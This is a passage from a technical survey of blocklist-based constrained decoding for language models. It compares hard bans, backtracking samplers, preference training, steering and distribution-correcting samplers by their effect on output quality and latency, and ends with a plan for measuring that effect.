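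Keeping a separate list for each product avoids some errors without any new software. Ngo and colleagues edited the Carnegie Mellon list so that it would no longer remove pages for words such as "asian" and "canadian". Veale recommends matching a list to local norms by using sources that grade words by region and severity, but warns that the grades are subjective. Hatebase, for example, rated "kraut" as offensive as "Nazi". Even one product can have users with very different needs. Copilot drew complaints from schools, hospitals and the fashion industry.

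Explaining why output stopped would have saved Copilot's users much of the work of finding out for themselves. An autocomplete tool can't interrupt people with a message every time it blocks something, but it could show a small icon that opens an explanation. Companies are reluctant to do this because it helps people work out what is on the list, though secrecy protected Copilot's list poorly anyway. Veale adds that platforms with automated word lists often can't give a convincing reason for blocking a particular text.

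A ban inside beam search is harder to explain to users, because the system still produces text. It could record when a banned token would have ranked first and mark the suggestion as altered, but a user who sees that mark on a five-word suggestion may prefer no suggestion.

An appeal route lets users challenge a blocklist entry, provided that someone with the authority to change the list replies. It works best when the filter visibly withholds text. A programmer whose tool stops at "gender" can report the problem, but one whose tool leaves Israel out of a country menu may never notice. A customer who later can't select Israel has no reason to suspect a blocklist.

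## Measuring the effect on output quality

When a ban blocks a word, it also changes the text that follows, because the model continues from whatever it wrote instead. With an ordinary list of swearwords, the average effect on quality looks tiny. Ahmed and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 continue 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with and without a ban on whole words from the list. The ban raised perplexity, as measured by a larger Llama model, only from 14.45 to 14.50.

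An average quality score is a poor measure of how a ban affects the sentences it changes, since most continuations were never likely to include a listed word. A ban could ruin one text in a hundred and barely move the average. Tests of much stricter bans make the damage easier to see, but they overstate the effect of a normal blocklist.

### Thousands of overused phrases

Paech and colleagues tested bans on "slop", the stock phrases that language models overuse. They had the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 write 2,000 stories and listed the words and phrases most overrepresented compared with human writing. The name "Elara" came up about 85,000 times as often as in human text. The lists had 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 entries. Half the entries on the shortest list were single words, and the rest were phrases of two or three words.

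For each list and method, the team generated 1,000 outputs and had GPT-5 grade them for spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. The unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100.

The simplest method was to apply a logit bias of −100 to the first token of every blocklist entry. With 8,000 entries, the quality score fell to 28, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Banning thousands of first tokens leaves the model with little ordinary vocabulary.

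Paech and colleagues did not test a ban on complete sequences. They mention beam search with prefix trees as earlier work but don't compare it with their own method. The collapse to 28 is therefore strong evidence against long lists of first-token bans, but not against hard bans in general.

The Antislop Sampler uses backtracking. When the model generates a listed phrase, the sampler returns to the start of the phrase, lowers the first token's probability at that position only, and draws again. In its developers' own tests, it removed every listed phrase, and the quality score was slightly higher than the unmodified model's.

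The sampler can also apply a soft penalty. A setting *s* between 0 and 1 determines how far the probability of the first token falls:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, *s* is 0.2 and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next best token, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty divides 0.99 by 100, leaving 0.0099. The sampler discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so it discards "Mural" and still writes "Tapestry". It then ignores the match at that position to avoid an endless loop. With *s* at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases in normal writing but still used them when prompted to.

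This flexibility suits clichés better than slurs, which need the hard setting.

### What backtracking costs

Backtracking cut throughput (text generated per second) by 69% with a blocklist of 1,000 entries and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Their faster version of the sampler also checks for listed phrases only after generating each chunk of text, so it discards more text than necessary.

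The overhead depends on how often the sampler backtracks, and these lists contain the phrases the model writes most often. A list of insults that the model rarely writes would trigger far less backtracking, even if it were just as long.

To avoid the delay, the team also trained the model to avoid the phrases by itself. Each training example for their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), is a text that stops just before a listed phrase. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the preferred ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". Training minimises

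L = L_pref + λ₁ × L_target + λ₂ × L_other

L_pref is high while the rejected token scores higher than the preferred ones, and drops to zero once the preferred tokens lead by a set margin. L_target gives the logits of the rejected and preferred tokens some leeway but keeps them from moving too far. L_other keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values, without that leeway. The team compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on preferred and rejected answers.

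| Version | Listed phrases removed, 2,000 entries | Quality, 2,000 entries | Listed phrases removed, 8,000 entries | Quality, 8,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% | 67.8 | 0% | 67.8 |
| FTPO | 92.4% | 68.9 | 83.4% | 67.5 |
| DPO | 82.0% | 63.0 | 81.4% | 54.6 |

FTPO preserves quality well, but it can't replace a ban because it leaves between 8% and 17% of the listed phrases in the text. It could reduce the computation a ban requires, since the model would start fewer listed phrases and so backtrack less often.

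### Blocking the model's first choice

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, went further and masked the model's most likely next token whenever it would start a new word, so that the model took its second choice. Their software can also mask the top two, four or eight tokens. They then took the school maths problems the model could solve without the mask and counted how many it still solved with it.

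When only the top token was masked, the results depended heavily on whether the model had been given extra training to follow requests (instruction tuning).

| Model | Still solved, without instruction tuning | Still solved, with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |

Larger models also did better under the mask. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters still solved 93% of its problems, while the one with 0.5 billion solved 6%. Answers were about 1.4 times as long with the mask as without it.

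The mask restricts the model far more than a blocklist would, because it acts at almost every word. In Facebook's Reddit test, only 1.7% of the chatbot's replies contained a listed word. If replies average 20 words and each contains at most one listed word, a ban would intervene about once in 1,200 words. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to predict how a blocklist would affect a model's arithmetic.

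Kamijo and colleagues found few simple arithmetic mistakes in the instruction-tuned Llama model's wrong answers. More often, the model repeated a fragment until it reached the length limit, or never arrived at an answer. One answer split the number 216 into longer and longer sums. A forced word can thus spoil text well beyond the point where the ban took effect, and a reviewer who reads only the sentence with the replacement will miss this.

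The position of the mask mattered more than its strength. When the team masked the top two tokens only in the middle of words, accuracy fell to between 0.01 and 0.05 in all four model families. Gemma scored 0.01 with this mask and 0.81 with a stronger intervention at word starts. A model blocked at the start of a word can use a synonym, but once it has written "cat" and can't add "atonic", it may have to invent an ending. This is a reason to backtrack to the start of a listed word instead of blocking its last piece.

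Almost every program failed the test, because keywords such as "def" and "return" have no synonyms. A blocklist wouldn't normally contain keywords, but names already defined in a program can't be replaced with synonyms either. If a program has a field called "gender", a coding tool that can't write the word may refer to a field that doesn't exist.

### Writing without a letter

Paech and colleagues cite an early vocabulary-filtering experiment from 2022, which blocked GPT-2 from generating any token that contained the letter "e". Its designers reported that models could stay coherent even under filters this heavy.

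GPT-2's perplexity on books written without the letter "e" fell from 237 to 212 when a filter banned that letter, but this is weaker evidence of better output than it sounds. Perplexity could hardly have risen, because removing tokens that never occur in a text and renormalising raises the probability of the tokens that do. The score also measures how well the model predicts someone else's writing rather than how well it writes. The filter's designers saw filtered models produce gibberish, repetition and profanity, and thought this more likely when a filter removed many probable tokens.

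Later models have been better at writing without the letter "e". *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) describes rewriting *The Great Gatsby* this way and reports that Llama 3's results were more faithful and readable than those from Llama 2 or T5, an older Google model.

Human ratings show the effect of the ban itself more clearly. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, to do five short writing tasks while avoiding one of the five vowels. Four raters, who didn't know which method had produced each text, scored quality from 1 to 5. Texts written with no ban averaged 4.68, but all contained the forbidden letter. With a hard ban on tokens containing that letter, the average was 3.56.

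The texts generated under a ban show the same damage within words. With "i" banned, instructions for tying a tie measured the fabric in "unches". With "a" banned, a history of artificial intelligence described scientists "investiging" models. The model had already selected a word and, when the ban blocked part of it, continued with the nearest permitted spelling.

### Instructions, bans and steering

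A ban has to be compared with the alternatives, the simplest of which is asking the model to avoid the words. Candussio and colleagues compared the two stem-based bans with instructions alone and a method called steering, using 194 cards from the Italian version of Taboo. Both bans stopped Gemma 3 from using any forbidden word.

Steering changes the model's internal calculations. For each forbidden word, the team found the feature that responded most strongly to it, then pushed the model away from those features at every step. Steering often failed to block the words, and 31% of the descriptions still contained one in exactly the listed form. It also made the model switch out of Italian in about 45% of the descriptions that people checked, compared with 6% for the bans and none for instructions.

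Descriptions written under a ban were more useful than expected. People guessed the target word from 38% of them, compared with 31% of those written with steering and 23% of those written under instructions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that telling a model to avoid certain words makes its descriptions overcautious and vague, while banning the words leads to a more precise paraphrase.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63 under the bans and 15 out of 64 under instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. The bans also made one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched off, more likely to give away the answer. It used the target word in 17.5% of its descriptions under either ban but only 3.1% under instructions. If guessers saw some of those descriptions, the results would overstate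 how informative descriptions were under the bans.

The leaks point to a risk for blocklists too. The rules of the game forbid the target word, but the software didn't ban it, and when the model couldn't use its usual vocabulary, it produced the most obvious word left. In a product, that word may be an insult missing from the blocklist, as with "burro" in the MinTox test.

Fluent output can also be wrong. Under one ban, the model described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. The sentence was grammatical and would have scored reasonably well on perplexity. By comparison, people's descriptions led others to the right word at least 85% of the time.

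### Getting closer to the true probabilities

Some of the damage comes from renormalisation, which made "identical" far too likely after the ban on "idiots". An exact correction depends on the chance that a partial text will end up permitted, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls the survival probability. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the exact calculation as generally impractical, because it requires the total probability of every permitted continuation. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations, mostly for sampling.

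Rejection sampling, the oldest method, generates a whole text, discards it if it contains a listed word and starts again. The texts it keeps have exactly the same relative probabilities as under the original model. If each token has a chance *p* of completing a blocklist entry, a text of *d* tokens needs 1 / (1 − p)^d attempts on average. For 200 tokens, that is 1.02 attempts when *p* is 0.0001 and about 28,500 when *p* is 0.05, as might happen if a whole letter is banned.

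For a sampler with an ordinary blocklist, starting again is accurate and takes little extra computation on average. But some prompts will make a listed word very likely, so the system needs a limit on attempts. The method is useless for beam search, which would find the same text again.

Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp) was designed for grammar-aligned decoding, which makes a model follow a formal grammar without distorting the relative probabilities of valid outputs. When ASAp rejects a text, it subtracts that text's probability from every step that led to it, then starts again. In the "idiots" example, one rejection is enough to correct the probability of "id". Removing the 0.36 for "idiots" cuts it from 0.40 to 0.04, and dividing by the remaining 0.64 gives the correct value, 0.0625.

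Real models have far more ways to fail, and ASAp has to encounter each one. Melcer and colleagues developed a compromise, Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD), which can keep part of the text after a failure instead of starting over. It goes through the text token by token and compares each token's old probability with the corrected one. If the probability has fallen, AprAD keeps the token with a chance equal to the corrected probability divided by the old. It replaces the first token it rejects and continues from there.

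For "id", that chance is 0.0625 / 0.40, or about 16%, so AprAD usually goes back and picks another word, such as "kind". It would write "They are identical" about 6.7% of the time. The correct figure is 4.4%, and masking with renormalisation gives 28%.

The vowel test shows what each method costs when failures are frequent:

| Method | Quality, 1 to 5 | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|
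| No ban | 4.68 | 1 |
| Hard ban | 3.56 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 |

ASAp scored worst because it often reached the limit of 2,000 model runs after only a few words. When failures are rare, both methods need few extra model runs. In a second test, which banned calls to functions that don't exist, AprAD needed only 1.6% more model runs than generation with no ban for a code model with 15 billion parameters, and ASAp needed 11% more.

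Locally constrained resampling, from Ahmed and colleagues, revises a whole sentence at once:

1. The model writes a sentence without any ban.
2. The system scores versions of the sentence that differ by one token, to estimate how well each alternative would fit at each position.
3. It treats the positions as independent, which makes it possible to rule out every listed word exactly, and draws a permitted sentence from what remains.
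4. It repeats this several times, then picks one of the permitted sentences. Their weights correct for the simplification in step 3.

In the Llama 3 test, resampling produced the same perplexity as the plain ban, 14.50, but less toxic text. The share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 38.3% without a ban, 32.4% with the plain ban and 28.0% with resampling. A plain ban can remove the last word of an insult and leave the hostile sentence that led up to it, while resampling can change the earlier words too.

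Ahmed and colleagues report no running times, but step 2 requires a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change one token in a 20-token sentence. The team did not have enough computing power to consider them all, so they used only the most likely alternatives.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHIM, a method that does most of its computation before generation. SHIM generates 1,000 outputs without a constraint, labels each as valid or invalid, and trains a small model to estimate the probability that the output will be valid, given the next token and the current position in the grammar. During decoding, it adds the logarithm of that estimate to each permitted token's logit. On a set of 14 small grammars, the two main versions of SHIM came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking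 did, and no version took more than 1.25 times as long as masking. On the full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, and SHIM took three or four seconds.

Nobody has shown that SHIM works for word lists. A grammar rejects many unconstrained outputs, so 1,000 samples contain many failures to learn from. If only 1.7% of outputs contain a listed word, 1,000 samples contain only about 17 failures. A position in a prefix tree also provides less information than a position in a grammar, because it provides none until a listed phrase has begun.

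*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes an alternative sampler that always has a permitted text ready and gets closer to the correct distribution the longer it runs. In a small timing test, Özgü and colleagues found this sampler 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the constraint applied and rewards good complete outputs.

Many products don't need this correction. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish producing one acceptable text from producing acceptable texts in the proportions the model would have given them, and note that the first is easier and often enough. An email assistant needs one good suggestion or none, and a beam search that leaves the remaining scores unchanged already ranks its finished candidates correctly. Correction is more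 useful in a chat assistant that samples long answers, where one badly chosen word can affect everything after it.

### A measurement plan

The first figure to collect is the hit rate, the share of outputs that the ban changes. It can be calculated from the paired runs used to count misses, one with the ban off and one with it on. If the generator uses sampling, both runs have to start from the same random seed, as they did in Melcer and colleagues' work, so that the texts differ only after the ban has acted.

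The outputs then fall into three groups. The figures here are invented, with quality rated from 1 to 5.

| Group | Outputs | Quality, ban off | Quality, ban on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98,500 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Changed, listed word in the original | 1,200 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Changed, no listed word in the original | 300 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The overall average falls by only about 0.01, even though 1,500 outputs are clearly worse. Melcer and colleagues' code test also showed a smaller difference when averaged over all tasks. Across all tasks, the 15-billion-parameter model solved 30.8% with a plain ban and 31.6% with AprAD. On the tasks where the two methods' outputs differed, it solved 22.1% and 25.9%.

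The third group should be almost empty if the system bans only complete sequences. If it is large, the ban usually covers first tokens or pieces of words, and the team should fix that before judging quality.

Reviewers then rate pairs from the changed groups, again without knowing which text had the ban. If the rating differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 200 pairs give the average change to within about 0.17 points at 95% confidence. Reviewers need to read whole outputs because the damage may come well after the replacement. Automatic checks can help with some products. A coding tool can run the program, and a completion tool can count how often users accept a changed suggestion.

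Teams can decide which pairs to read first with a measure from Kamijo and colleagues, injected surprisal:

ΔS = log₂(p_preferred / p_chosen)

ΔS is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the banned token's probability and its replacement's, both taken from the model before the ban. If the ban replaces "iots" at 0.90 with "entical" at 0.07, ΔS is about 3.7 bits. A value near zero means the model had an almost equally good alternative. Blocklist entries with high values are the most likely to produce nonsense.

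Latency also needs separate figures for changed and unchanged outputs. A plain ban adds a similar small delay to every request, but backtracking and second searches delay only the requests that trigger the blocklist. A system could meet a latency target like Google's for Smart Compose, which covered 90% of requests, even if the 1.5% of requests with changed outputs each took several seconds.
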